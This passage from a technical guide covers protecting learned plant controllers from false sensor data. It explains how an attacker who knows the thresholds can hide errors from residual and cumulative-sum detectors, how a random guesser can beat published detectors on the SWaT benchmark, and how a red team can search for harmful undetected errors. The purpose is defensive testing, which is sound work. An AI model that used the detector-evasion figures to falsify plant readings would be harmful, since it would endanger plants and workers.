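If the expected total reward is 10, and the controller receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state worth 10 with $\gamma = 0.9$, the deviation is $10 - 1 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$. Single deviations vary because the plant is partly random, so the method averages them for each state-action pair, ignores pairs with too few visits, and compares the largest average with a threshold.

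The threshold depends on $\epsilon$, the largest error in the controller's value estimates. With genuine readings, $\hat{Q}$ can be wrong by $\epsilon$ and $\gamma\hat{V}$ by $\gamma\epsilon$, so the averages settle within $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ of zero. An imperfect simulator produces some next states too often and others too rarely, which shifts the averages. Rani and Franceschetti call the smallest such shift, over all combinations of state and action, the minimum value drift, $\Phi_{\min}$. The controller's own errors can hide up to $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ of it, and what remains must still exceed the threshold:

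$$\Phi_{\min} - (1+\gamma)\epsilon > (1+\gamma)\epsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \Phi_{\min} > 2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$$

The controller's knowledge of the plant must be more accurate than the attacker's. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 in 80 percent of cases and to a state worth nothing otherwise, with the same immediate reward either way. If the attacker's simulator uses 70 percent instead, the shift is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 0.9$. When $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the condition requires a shift of more than 0.76, so 0.9 is large enough. When $\epsilon$ is 0.5, it requires more than 1.9, and the controller's own errors could hide the attack.

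### How far the guarantee reaches

The condition is strict because $\Phi_{\min}$ is a minimum over all combinations of state and action. If the attacker's simulator is exactly right for even one combination, $\Phi_{\min}$ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds, although the test may still detect errors elsewhere. The test can also miss errors that don't affect the reward. For example, if a tank controller's reward depends only on steam use, a simulator that predicts the wrong tank level may cause no deviation.

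Defenders may also find it hard to know the plant better than an attacker does. Engineers usually train industrial RL controllers in a simulator, so the value estimates include that simulator's errors, and more training there won't remove them. An attacker who watches the real plant avoids those errors. Rani and Franceschetti show that the attacker's best method is to count how often each state follows another, and that the resulting error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. An intruder who reads PLC memory unnoticed for months could therefore end up with a more accurate model of the plant than the defender has.

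The guarantee holds only as the number of observations grows without limit, so it doesn't show how long detection takes. It covers attackers who act intermittently, but the shift shrinks in proportion to the time they are active. If an attacker is active a tenth of the time, the minimum value drift must be ten times as large to compensate.

The proof also assumes a finite number of states, each of which the controller visits often. A controller with 20 inputs, each divided into ten steps, would have $10^{20}$ states, far too many to visit. Rani and Franceschetti tested the method on a random walk with 11 positions and three actions, where the reward is highest in the middle. The controller trained on 5,000 samples and the attacker on 1,000. The largest average deviation stayed below the threshold in normal operation and rose above it during the attack. In further simulations, with 1,000 trials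 for each combination of training times, the amount of training the controller needed to detect the attack grew in proportion to the attacker's training.

The test used a discount factor of 0.4, so a reward three steps ahead counted for only 6 percent of its full value. A plant controller that acts every second has to account for rewards much further ahead. According to the paper's formula, the training needed grows with $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is about 400 times larger at a discount factor of 0.9 than at 0.4.

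Rani and Franceschetti leave neural networks, continuous states, and plants that change after training to future work. A worn pump or a new product would shift the deviations just as an attacker's simulator does. Still, a plant whose controller already has value estimates can record the deviations with little extra work if it keeps the value network after training. A lasting shift would justify checking the instruments by hand, whatever its cause.

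## Responding to a suspect reading

Checking an instrument by hand may take half an hour, and the controller has to keep choosing actions in the meantime. After an alarm, a plant can keep using the reading, give it less weight, replace it with an estimate, hand control to the fallback controller, or shut down. Engineers have to program this choice in advance, because the example tank can overflow in two minutes.

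The right response depends on how soon the plant could become dangerous and how certain the diagnosis is:

| What the checks show | Danger is hours away | Danger is minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| One weak alarm, perhaps a false one | Keep the reading and send someone to check it | Give the reading less weight and move the target away from the limit |
| One sensor clearly false, the others sound | Use an estimate while technicians repair the sensor | Use an estimate briefly, then hand over |
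| Several sensors suspect | Hand over to the fallback controller | Shut down |

The time to danger should be calculated from the worst state the evidence allows. If the level reading is 2.0 metres but the flow meters imply 2.3, the tank may be only 300 mm from overflowing. If the level is rising at 5 mm a second, that leaves one minute, and closing the inflow takes 30 seconds. The PLC should therefore close the inflow before the cause of the mismatch is diagnosed.

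How certain the diagnosis must be depends on what a mistake would cost. If $p$ is the probability that the reading is false, $C_h$ the cost of the harm it would cause, and $C_r$ the cost of responding needlessly, a response is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_h}$$

If an overflow would cost a million dollars and a needless shutdown would cost 100,000 dollars, the plant should shut down once $p$ exceeds 9 percent. If a needless switch to the fallback controller costs only 1,000 dollars, the plant should switch once $p$ exceeds 0.1 percent. A good fallback controller therefore lets a plant act on much weaker evidence.

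Giving a reading less weight helps with extra noise or brief spikes, but not with a lasting error. In the plant model used to compare sensors, $K$ sets how strongly each reading corrects the estimated level. If the sensor drifts by 1 mm a second, the estimate eventually lags the reading by 10 mm when $K$ is 0.1 and by 100 mm when $K$ is 0.01. After that, the estimate drifts as fast as the sensor, so cutting the weight to a tenth delays the error by about 90 seconds.

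### Finding the false sensor

Overlapping checks can show which instrument made a mass balance fail, as long as each check uses a different set. In the tank, predicting the inflow from the valve position makes three checks possible:

| False instrument | Mass balance using the inflow meter | Inflow meter against valve position | Mass balance using valve position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level transmitter | Fails | Passes | Fails |
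| Inflow meter | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Outflow meter | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Valve position sensor | Passes | Fails | Fails |

A false reading from the level transmitter produces the same pattern as one from the outflow meter, so these checks can't show which instrument is wrong. A second meter further down the outlet pipe could, and so could measuring the depth by hand.

The table assumes that only one instrument is false. In a larger plant, software can leave out each sensor in turn and test whether the remaining readings agree. With two false sensors, it has to leave out pairs, and the number of combinations grows quickly. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) gives half the sensors as the usual limit. Once that many are false, no such search is guaranteed to work.

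### Probabilities and test actions

Checks miss errors and raise false alarms, so one pattern of passes and failures rarely shows for certain whether a sensor is compromised. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) keep a running probability that each sensor is compromised. They tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a cart that has to balance an upright pole. A wheel encoder measures the cart's position and speed, a camera measures its position and the pole's angle, and a motion sensor measures the cart's acceleration and the pole's turning rate. Software combines these measurements into one estimate of position, speed, angle and turning rate, and a cumulative-sum detector raises separate alerts for each of the four.

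The method uses a map of which sensors contribute to which quantity. If alerts appear for position and speed only, the encoder is the likeliest culprit, since a false camera should also disturb the angle and a false motion sensor the turning rate. After a set of alerts $a$, the probability $\pi$ that a sensor is compromised becomes

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi\,P(a \mid \text{compromised})}{\pi\,P(a \mid \text{compromised}) + (1-\pi)\,P(a \mid \text{sound})}$$

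Suppose a detector raises an alert 70 percent of the time when a sensor is compromised and 5 percent of the time when it is sound, roughly the rates in the experiment. If the initial probability that the sensor is compromised is 1 percent, it rises to 12 percent after one alert, 66 percent after two and 97 percent after three. This calculation treats successive alerts as independent. In practice one alert makes the next more likely, and Andersson and Dán's model accounts for that. When a sensor becomes too suspect, the method disables it and re-estimates the recent past without its readings.

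If the alerts leave a sensor in doubt, the method can try a test action:

1. It estimates the plant's state twice, with the suspect sensor and without it.
2. It predicts the next reading from each estimate.
3. It chooses the command that makes the two predictions differ most, considering only commands that should keep the plant safe whichever estimate is right.
4. It compares the next reading with both predictions and updates the probability.

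Test actions disturb the plant, so they are worth using only when the answer is uncertain. After tuning against simulated attacks, the method used them when the probability was between 50 and 59 percent.

Andersson and Dán ran each attack 50 times and compared their method with five others. One had no defence, three gave less weight to suspicious readings, and one ignored every sensor after an alarm and relied on predictions. Some of the five kept the pole up through a half-second attack on the encoder, but all of them let it fall every time in the longer attacks. The last method's predictions drifted, even though the researchers gave it the exact end time of each attack. Their own method failed far less often because it kept using the sound sensors. This held even when two of the three sensors were false for two seconds, although the method has no guarantee when more than half the sensors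 are false.

A version without test actions failed more often, especially when the attack involved several sensors. It also kept treating a sensor as suspect for longer after an attack. For about a second after one attack on the encoder ended, it still attributed alerts caused by the motion sensor to the encoder. The version with test actions stopped flagging the encoder sooner.

All of this was simulated with a conventional controller, and the false data were constant offsets. The model also treats attacks on different sensors as independent, which is wrong for sensors that share a gateway.

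The test actions would not work on the example tank. They only work on a plant that responds differently in different states, and in a tank with straight walls, a given volume of liquid raises the level by the same amount whether the tank is nearly empty or nearly full. If a tank instead widens towards the top, with an area of 8 square metres at a depth of 1.5 metres and 10 at 2.0 metres, adding 0.4 cubic metres raises the level by about 50 mm at the lower depth and 40 mm at the higher one. A sensor with a constant offset still measures that rise correctly, so the test would help show which depth is right. In the straight-walled tank, changing the inflow can still expose a frozen or replayed reading, as a watermark does.

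### How long an estimate stays usable

When the level transmitter gives false readings but the flow meters are accurate, the PLC can calculate the level by adding up the flows, starting from a level reading taken before the error began. Andersson and Dán keep a short record of past readings for this purpose. But if the transmitter has been drifting for longer than the record covers, the estimate will include the error, and only an independent measurement can correct it.

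Small flow-meter errors also accumulate. If the plant can tolerate a level error of $E$, the estimate starts with an error of $e_0$, and it drifts at a rate $d$, the time limit is

$$T = \frac{E - e_0}{d}$$

In the tank, flow meters each wrong by 1 percent can make the estimate drift by 0.08 mm a second at full flow. With a tolerance of 100 mm and a starting error of 10 mm, the time limit for using the estimate is about 19 minutes. After that, the PLC should hand over or shut down automatically, since operators may have grown used to a display that looks normal. A learned forecast can also replace a reading, but its drift rate is harder to bound, so it needs a shorter limit.

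### Controllers that have never lost an input

Leaving the input blank is riskier for a learned controller than giving it an estimate, because it may never have trained without that input.

A controller trained with randomly chosen inputs missing may still fail when it loses one particular input. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *Admissable*, trained controllers for three simulated walking robots with one input missing in each run, then tested them without the input whose loss did the most damage. When the missing input was chosen at random during training, the controller with 105 inputs performed catastrophically. With that many inputs, random selection seldom removes any particular one, and averaging performance over all the possible gaps would hide the problem. Training more often without the inputs whose loss did the most damage improved worst-case performance for all three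 robots.

Training a controller with too many sensors missing can also make it less reliable. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, controllers had to shape the plasma in a simulated fusion machine with 29 percent of its magnetic sensors disabled. Those trained with 50 or 70 percent of sensors missing sometimes lost the intended type of plasma shape. The one trained with 30 percent missing had an average error of 4.1 cm, and it also worked on the real machine.

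In both studies, the same inputs were missing throughout a run, but a plant's sensor usually fails partway through one. Unless the controller has been trained to handle losing that input mid-run, the plant should replace the missing reading with an estimate or hand over control.

### Handing over and back

Some learned controllers already hand over control automatically. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports live trials of one such controller at two sites. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it returned control to the building's existing control sequence whenever none of its possible actions was safe. This rule would not protect against a false temperature reading that makes a dangerous action look safe, so failed input checks also have to trigger a handover.

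The fallback controller must not depend on the suspect reading. In the tank example, it could ignore the level reading for a while and match the inflow to the metered outflow.

A sudden switch can jolt the plant. Suppose the learned controller is holding the inflow at 0.02 cubic metres per second and the fallback is a PI controller, whose command is $u = K_p e + I$, where $e$ is the current error and $I$ the accumulated past error. While it is idle, $I$ may keep growing because its commands have no effect. On taking over, it might open the inflow fully. To prevent this, the PLC sets

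$$I = u_{\text{last}} - K_p\,e$$

at the moment of handover, where $u_{\text{last}}$ is the last command the valve received. The fallback then starts at 0.02 and moves gradually from there.

Smooth transfer can be dangerous because it preserves the last command, even if a false reading caused it. If the learned controller has just opened the inflow valve fully, the fallback will start with it fully open. Near a safety limit, the PLC should move the valve straight to a safe position, even though the sudden change will jolt the process.

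The end of an alarm is a poor reason to switch back. A sensor with a constant offset of 50 mm passes the tank's rate-of-change test again after nine seconds. Before returning to the learned controller, the plant should require:

- an explanation of the alarm, or a comparison of the sensor with an independent measurement
- a period in which every check passes, long enough to stop the plant from switching back and forth
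- fresh data in any memory of past readings that the controller uses
- an operator's approval

The return needs a smooth transfer as well.

### Alarms provoked on purpose

An attacker may benefit even if the plant detects the false data. If any failed check shuts the plant down, falsifying one poorly protected sensor is enough to stop production. Forcing a switch to manual control can also waste steam. ENEOS Materials' controller used about 40 percent less steam than manual control, so returning that column to manual would raise its steam use by about two-thirds. Repeated false alarms may also lead staff to switch the checks off.

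Plants can limit this by matching the response to the evidence. One failed check on an unprotected signal might justify an estimate or a handover. Before the monitoring software orders a shutdown, it could require failures in two checks that share no sensors or network path. This rule must not apply to the safety instrumented system, which has to act on its own measurement. Staff should also investigate repeated handovers as possible attacks, even if each one ended harmlessly.

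### From alarm to handover in the tank

In the slipping-sensor example, with an inflow of 0.03 cubic metres per second and an outflow of 0.02, the plant has ten minutes before the tank overflows. Its response could run as follows:

| Time since the slip began | Event | True level |
|---|---|---|
| 17 seconds | The mass balance fails, and the PLC replaces the level reading with an estimate | 2.02 m |
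| 2 minutes | The estimate's time limit expires, and the fallback controller takes over | About 2.0 m |
| 10 minutes | A worker measures the depth by hand | 2.24 m |

The inflow meter agrees with the valve position, so either the level transmitter or the outflow meter must be wrong. The PLC estimates the level from the flows, starting from a reading two minutes old, and the learned controller reduces the inflow. If the outflow meter is the one that is wrong, reading 0.01 too low, reducing the inflow is a mistake and the real level will fall by 1 mm a second. The estimate could then be wrong by 100 mm after 100 seconds, so its time limit here is much shorter than 19 minutes.

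The fallback controller sets the inflow to the outflow reading plus 0.005, halfway between the values appropriate to the two explanations. The tank then fills at 0.5 mm a second if the level transmitter is false, or drains at that rate if the outflow meter is false. Either way, the worker has more than ten minutes to reach the tank. By the time the worker measures the depth, it should be 2.24 metres in the first case and 1.64 metres in the second, so even a rough measurement will show which instrument is false.

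The transmitter is giving the false reading, so the PLC can restart its estimate from 2.24 metres and bring the level down. Until technicians replace the transmitter, someone has to measure the depth about every 15 minutes. If nobody can, the plant should close the inflow. At full demand, the tank would then drain from its target level in 11 minutes, so the equipment downstream needs to stop too.

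### A safety system with its own sensors

If the worker never arrives, the level keeps rising until it reaches a switch at 2.4 metres, about 15 minutes after the slip began. The switch belongs to the safety instrumented system and closes a separate valve on the inflow. Even at the fastest rise, the level gains 150 mm in the 30 seconds the valve takes to close, which leaves 50 mm to spare.

The switch helps only because it is independent. Suppose it or its valve fails one time in 100, and false readings cause the level to reach the switch once a year. The tank would then overflow about once a century. If the safety system used the same transmitter as the controller, the same false readings would mislead both, and the tank would overflow every year. Tan and colleagues describe the same problem for safeguarding controllers in general, which may have to rely on deliberately misleading measurements.

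Separate sensors aren't enough if the learned controller can change the trip limit, bypass the switch or command the shut-off valve. The safety system should accept no input from the learned controller and should work even when that controller has crashed. Engineers should also count how often the safety system trips. If a learned controller runs the process closer to the limit and trips increase from one in ten years to one a year, overflows become ten times as likely with the same safety equipment.

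### Official guidance and manual operation

Government guidance supports most of these measures but doesn't specify how to set them. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), written with Australia's cyber agency and seven partners, advises plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. The threshold also has to cover the input checks, because a threshold on outputs alone would miss the slipping sensor, where the measured level stays on target throughout.

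CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend training staff to check AI results against other sensors and their own senses, and planning how to bypass or replace the AI. They advise limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary. In a plant like the tank, people can't approve a command every second, but they can still decide when the learned controller may resume control.

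The agencies want AI systems to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual operation, but many plants may not be ready to run manually. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity training company SANS (2026) asked 696 practitioners in its annual industrial security survey whether their critical processes could sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Only 15 percent said they were fully capable, 34 percent said partially, and 40 percent didn't know.

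SANS also surveyed security executives, and every one who answered expected production to continue if the company's office IT were fully compromised. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, cautions that the executives and practitioners answered different questions and that SANS doesn't give the number of executives. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey. Still, the practitioners' doubts are believable, because only 29 percent of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16 percent have never formally tested them.

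The 15 percent figure describes the loss of the whole central control system, which is much worse than losing one learned controller. A plant that keeps its conventional loops working can turn off the learned controller and carry on. If the attacker has also reached the conventional system, operators have to run the plant manually, using gauges that don't depend on that system. They need practice to do this, and the agencies warn that relying on AI can erode manual skills. In the survey, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

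### Keeping suspect data out of training

If a plant retrains its controller or detector on false readings, they can do harm long after technicians have replaced the sensor. The guidance recommends updating AI models regularly with new plant data and warns about accidental and deliberate data poisoning. To update its models safely, the plant has to quarantine suspect records.

Staff should quarantine data from the earliest time the error could have started, which may be long before the alarm. A level sensor that drifts by 1 mm an hour can take three days to trigger a divergence alarm. Unless staff can establish when the drift began, they should set aside everything since the last independent measurement. They need to remove complete records, not only the level readings, because the controller's actions and rewards during that period depended on the false level.

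Many RL controllers store past experience and reuse it repeatedly during training. Deleting false data from the historian does not change that store, so engineers also need to delete its entries from the same period. If the controller has already trained on the false data, they should restore a version of the controller saved before the error began.

Estimates also need a permanent label. If the historian stores them as measurements, a detector may learn that the level follows the flow meters perfectly and then raise alarms on an ordinary sensor.

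Quarantined records are useful for investigating the incident and testing the checks. Some will turn out to be genuine, perhaps from a new product or an unusually hot day. Staff should release those for training after confirming the readings. Otherwise the controller would not learn from unusual conditions, and an attacker could keep genuine data out of its training by provoking alarms.

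## Testing and accepting the checks

A response plan works only if alarms are rare enough for staff to take seriously and early enough for them to act on. Testing one check at a time can't show whether alarms will be rare enough, because a plant runs hundreds of checks at once and their false alarms add up.

### The false-alarm budget

Suppose a plant tests 500 signals every second, which is 43.2 million tests a day. If one test in 10,000 raises a false alarm, operators get about 4,300 false alarms a day. Cutting that to one a day requires a false alarm rate of about 2 in 100 million. With normally distributed noise, the threshold would have to be about 5.6 standard deviations, and real sensors usually produce more extreme values than that distribution predicts.

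It is easier to require two failures in a row before raising an alarm. If the errors are independent, the original tests then give a false alarm about once every two days, and each alarm comes one second later. But errors may not be independent, because a starting pump can disturb a reading for several seconds. If one false result in ten is followed by another, the plant still gets about 430 false alarms a day. Requiring two different checks to agree has the same problem when they share a sensor. Engineers should therefore count false alarms in plant records instead of multiplying probabilities.

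The acceptable rate of false alarms should depend on the response they trigger. A plant might accept one needless operator check a day, one needless handover a month and one needless shutdown in ten years. If a trial of $T$ days produces no false alarms, the engineer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below $3/T$ a day. Showing that needless handovers happen less than once a month therefore takes about 90 days without one. Showing the same for the shutdown rate would take 30 years, so that rate has to be estimated from the failure rates of the individual instruments.

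CISA and ASD's ACSC advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events. If a plant has one false alarm a day and one real case of bad data a month, about 97 percent of its alarms are false. Operators should know this, and each alarm should show the suspect sensor and the failed check so that they can investigate quickly.

### Detection time

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond before the plant becomes dangerous. In the example tank, detection can therefore take at most 90 seconds.

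Average detection times can hide failures. A check that catches nine errors in five seconds each and a tenth after ten minutes averages about 65 seconds, but the tank overflows in the tenth case. A better measure is the share of errors caught in time.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of scoring methods, describes one that counts an attack as detected only if an alarm comes within the attack's first $k$ samples. For the tank, $k$ should be at most 90. According to *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), most studies instead score each moment separately and ignore how long detection takes.

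### The largest error that can stay hidden

A detection rate measures how many of a fixed set of attacks are caught. An attacker who knows the thresholds can stay below them, so the detection rate for such attacks is zero. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposes measuring how far such an attacker could push the plant from normal operation in a given time. The paper plots this deviation against the average time between false alarms. If two detectors have the same false-alarm rate, the better one allows less deviation.

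The tank's two residual tests show why this is useful. A 14 mm threshold on each one-second residual and a cumulative sum with a 15 mm threshold both give a false alarm about once in three weeks. Even the fastest rise, 5 mm a second, could stay hidden from the single-residual test until the tank overflows. With an allowance of 0.1 mm a second, the cumulative sum limits the hidden error after $t$ seconds to

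$$E(t) = 15 + 0.1\,t \ \text{mm}$$

The error reaches 75 mm after ten minutes and takes about 98 minutes to reach the 600 mm that causes an overflow, or about 54 minutes if the flow meters' own errors happen to help the attacker. Adding a second transmitter, with an alarm that sounds when the two readings differ by 50 mm, would limit the error to about 60 mm indefinitely, provided the attacker can't falsify both readings.

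Urbina and colleagues applied their measure at the SWaT testbed, including in an experiment where a pH below 5 would damage the filter membranes. A linear model with a cumulative test had detected all the simple attacks they tried. An attacker who knew the detector could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes when the detector used a more detailed linear model, but needed more than five minutes when it used the best nonlinear model.

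In another experiment, the water in a tank could rise 0.3 metres above the high-level mark before overflowing. The single-residual test prevented a spill only at thresholds that caused many false alarms. A cumulative test prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes. The researchers considered this rate tolerable, but it amounts to more than eight false alarms a day from one tank, and they estimated it from only eight hours of normal operation.

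They also recorded traffic at a working US water utility with more than 100 controllers. The cumulative test again allowed less hidden deviation, and using a second, closely related signal to predict each reading reduced it further. In a simulated power grid, models that included the control commands limited the deviation roughly ten times better than models based only on past readings.

The result also depended on the controller. When the attacker falsified commands to the grid's equipment, a PI controller eventually brought the frequency back to normal, while a purely proportional controller left a lasting error. Neither controller corrected the effect of false sensor readings. An engineer should therefore measure the hidden deviation with the plant's learned controller in the loop, and again with the fallback controller.

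Later research has added information that these tests don't use. A project listed by CPS-VO, an online research archive, identified sensors by their noise with more than 90 percent accuracy and detected attacks on SWaT that were designed not to trigger statistical detectors. Urbina and colleagues warn that residual tests can't limit an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator.

### The SWaT testbed and its dataset

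Most published detectors have a score on SWaT, so an assessor is likely to find a SWaT score in a vendor's proposal. SWaT is a room-sized water treatment testbed at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It stores raw water, adjusts its chemistry, filters it, removes chlorine with ultraviolet light, purifies it by reverse osmosis and stores the product. Six PLCs run these stages, with six more as backups.

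*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the dataset recorded there in December 2015. The dataset covers 51 sensors and actuators over 11 days, seven of normal operation and four that include 41 attacks. Many studies count 36 attacks, leaving out five that had no physical effect.

A recording can't show whether an alarm would have prevented damage, because its readings stay the same whatever a new controller would have done. The recorded attacks also can't adapt to a new detector.

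### How random guesses beat trained detectors

Many studies use a scoring rule called point adjustment. If the detector raises an alarm at any point during an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected. The reasoning is that an operator who receives one alarm will investigate and find the rest of the attack.

Suppose a detector ignores its inputs and raises an alarm on a random 1 percent of samples. During a ten-minute attack sampled every second, it has a 99.8 percent chance of raising at least one alarm, and point adjustment then counts all ten minutes as detected. If attacks make up 12 percent of the data and all last ten minutes, its F1 score is about 0.96 with the adjustment and about 0.02 without it. It would also produce an average of 864 false alarms on a day without attacks.

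*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that random scores could match the best published detectors under this rule. Sarfraz and colleagues repeated the comparison on SWaT. Their range-wise score gives each attack equal weight, so one long attack can't dominate the result:

| Detector | F1 with point adjustment | Ordinary F1 | Range-wise F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
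| Random guesses | 0.963 | 0.218 | 0.217 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 | 0.765 | 0.331 |
| Graph Deviation Network | 0.866 | 0.810 | 0.385 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.895 | 0.833 | 0.574 |

With point adjustment, random guessing beat all seven published detectors in the study. Without it, principal component analysis did best, although it is much simpler than the neural networks. A linear model trained to copy the Graph Deviation Network scored 0.808, almost the same as the original. A vendor offering a complex detector should have to show that it beats a simple one on the buyer's own data.

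Ordinary F1 is also flawed, because it gives SWaT's ten-hour attack far more weight than a short one. Koistinen and colleagues found that some models detected only a few attacks but had almost the same F1 score as their best model. They also found that many apparent false alarms came just before a labelled attack and were related to it. Excluding these cut their physical-level model's false alarms by 40 percent.

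### Comparing recent scores

Several 2026 papers report very high scores on SWaT. *ASTRO* (2026) gives an F1 score of 0.99, and *Conditional Attribution* gives 0.975 for one of its models. Before comparing these with the 0.833 above, an assessor needs to know whether the researchers adjusted the scores, how they set the threshold and which data they tested on.

The choice of test data alone can change the score. *PhaseNet++* (2026) avoids point adjustment and sets its threshold without the attack labels. But it divides the data into windows, and about 21 percent of its test windows contain an attack. A detector that always raises an alarm would score 0.34 on those windows, compared with 0.22 on the data Sarfraz and colleagues used.

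Researchers have proposed several replacements for point adjustment. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random detectors could exploit them too. On 250 recordings, a single random attempt rarely came close to the best real detector. But when Lyu kept the best of 41 random attempts, random guessing reached at least 90 percent of the best real score in 98 percent of recordings on affiliation-F1, a lenient measure, and in 60 percent on the usual AUC.

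Measures based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, held up much better. The corresponding figure for the area under the precision-recall curve was 8 percent. Lyu did not test SWaT, where attacks are much more common than in those recordings. Still, an assessor should ask how many versions of a detector the vendor trained and whether the reported score comes from the best one.

*A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) compares more than 20 metrics and concludes that the right one depends on the task. A learned controller's task is to keep the plant safe, so the true tank level matters more than any of these metrics.

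### An acceptance trial in four stages

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing first on test equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in production. Before the trial starts, the engineer should write down the pass criteria and fix the thresholds. Otherwise the engineer may be tempted to adjust both until the checks pass.

1. **Replayed plant history.** The checks run on uncompressed records from a period that nobody used to set them. The records should include start-ups, shutdowns, maintenance and product changes. This stage measures false alarms. Engineers can also add errors to the records, but they can't observe how the plant would have responded.
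2. **Simulation.** The learned controller, the checks and the fallback controller run together on a simulated plant. Repeating the stress test of the controller with the checks switched on shows how much harm they prevent. Engineers can also try attacks that would damage real equipment.
3. **Hardware in the loop.** The plant's actual PLCs, network equipment and controller software run against the simulated process. This can expose late messages, clock faults, overloaded processors and filters that someone forgot to mention. It says little more about the physics than the simulation did, because the same kind of model supplies the readings.
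4. **Supervised operation.** The checks run on the live plant while the learned controller only gives advice, as it did at first in Yokkaichi. Engineers record every handover the checks would have ordered and find out why.

No single stage can provide all the evidence. Urbina and colleagues consider real plant data best for measuring false alarms, simulation best for measuring the damage from attacks, and a physical testbed partly suitable for both. An acceptance report should therefore list the stage each figure came from.

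During supervised operation, technicians can safely test some faults by disconnecting a transmitter or feeding a known current into its input card. The operators need to know about the test, and the safety instrumented system must stay active.

### What to test

The trial should cover faults, coordinated false data and time errors, as well as unusual but healthy operation. For the tank, the pass criteria might be:

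| Test | What the engineer does | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Broken wire | Sets the level signal to 0 mA | The PLC rejects the reading within five seconds |
| Slow error | Makes the level reading slip by 1 mm a second | The true level stays below the safety switch at 2.4 m |
| Stale data | Delays all level readings by one minute | The PLC rejects them under the 10-second age limit |
| Wrong clock | Moves one clock forward by a minute | The clock comparison raises an alarm, and control passes to the fallback |
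| Coordinated false data | Falsifies the level and both flows so that they agree | The independent switch prevents an overflow |
| Attacker who knows the checks | Searches for the most harmful error that raises no alarm | The true level stays below 2.6 m |
| Fast, genuine filling | Fills the tank at 5 mm a second | No check rejects the level reading |

Each test needs repeating at different tank levels and demands. For random faults, though not for attacks, 300 runs without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

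For the attacker test, engineers should give a separate team the plant model, the thresholds and the controller, and have it use the simulator to search for sensor errors that cause harm. The team can use a second RL agent, as researchers did with the grid controllers. Engineers should report the highest true level the team reaches without an alarm, and repeat the search for each group of sensors that one intruder could control, such as all those behind the same gateway.

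Testers should also record what kind of error each test used. *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026) notes that researchers usually combine the results for all attacks into one score, and proposes grouping attacks by how the signals behave. For the tank, a combined detection rate of 95 percent would be useless if all the missed errors were slow drifts.

Finally, engineers should test every automatic response by triggering it when nothing is wrong. Urbina and colleagues describe earlier work that tested whether the response to a false alarm could itself drive the plant into an unsafe state. In the tank, closing the inflow on a false alarm must not let the outlet pump run dry.

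### Records to ask for

An assessor should be able to trace every result back to the data and settings that produced it. The main records are:

- a list of the controller's inputs, with each one's sensor, network path, limits and maximum age
- a diagram of shared power supplies, gateways, clocks and calibration equipment
- the data used to set each threshold, and the separate data used to test it
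- the results of every test, including failures and abandoned versions
- a log of alarms, their causes and the time staff took to respond
- calibration records, and a list of checks that anyone has bypassed
- the version of the controller, detector and simulator in each test

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend giving an AI system its own identity in the logs. Without one, an investigator might not be able to tell whether the AI or a person moved a valve. The agencies also advise buyers to require that vendors report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

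### Keeping the checks valid

Passing the trial shows that the checks worked with one set of instruments, equipment and software. Some changes call for only a few new tests, while others call for most of the trial again:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Recalibrated sensor | Comparison with an independent measurement, and its residual checks |
| New pump, valve or pipe | Physical limits, plant model and time to danger |
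| Retrained controller | Simulation tests, then a period of advice only |
| Retrained detector | False-alarm count and all the error tests |
| New network equipment or PLC software | Hardware tests, especially for delays and clocks |

Recalibration can cause alarms even when technicians do it correctly. If a level sensor has drifted by 30 mm, correcting it makes the reading jump by 30 mm, and the older records still contain the error. The log should mark the correction so that nobody mistakes the jump for an attack or trains a detector on data that spans it.

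A retrained controller needs new tests even if the sensors and checks are the same. It may run the plant closer to a limit, which leaves less time before conditions become dangerous. It may also combine valve positions in new ways, which a detector trained on data from the old controller would treat as abnormal.

Staff may gradually relax the settings to stop false alarms, and some changes are much riskier than others. Doubling the tank's cumulative-sum threshold from 15 to 30 mm lets an attacker hide another 15 mm of error. Raising the allowance from 0.1 to 0.3 mm a second cuts the time an attacker needs to build up a hidden 600 mm error from 98 minutes to 33. Anyone who changes a setting should recalculate the largest error an attacker could hide and record it next to the new false-alarm rate.

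Thresholds can also become outdated even if nobody changes them. Shi and colleagues propose a simple check for this that needs no attack labels. They divide the chi-square value of the residuals by the number of residuals, take the median for each hour, and then take the median of those hourly values. In their tests, they kept the existing record of normal errors when the result was below 3 and considered updating it when the result was above 10.

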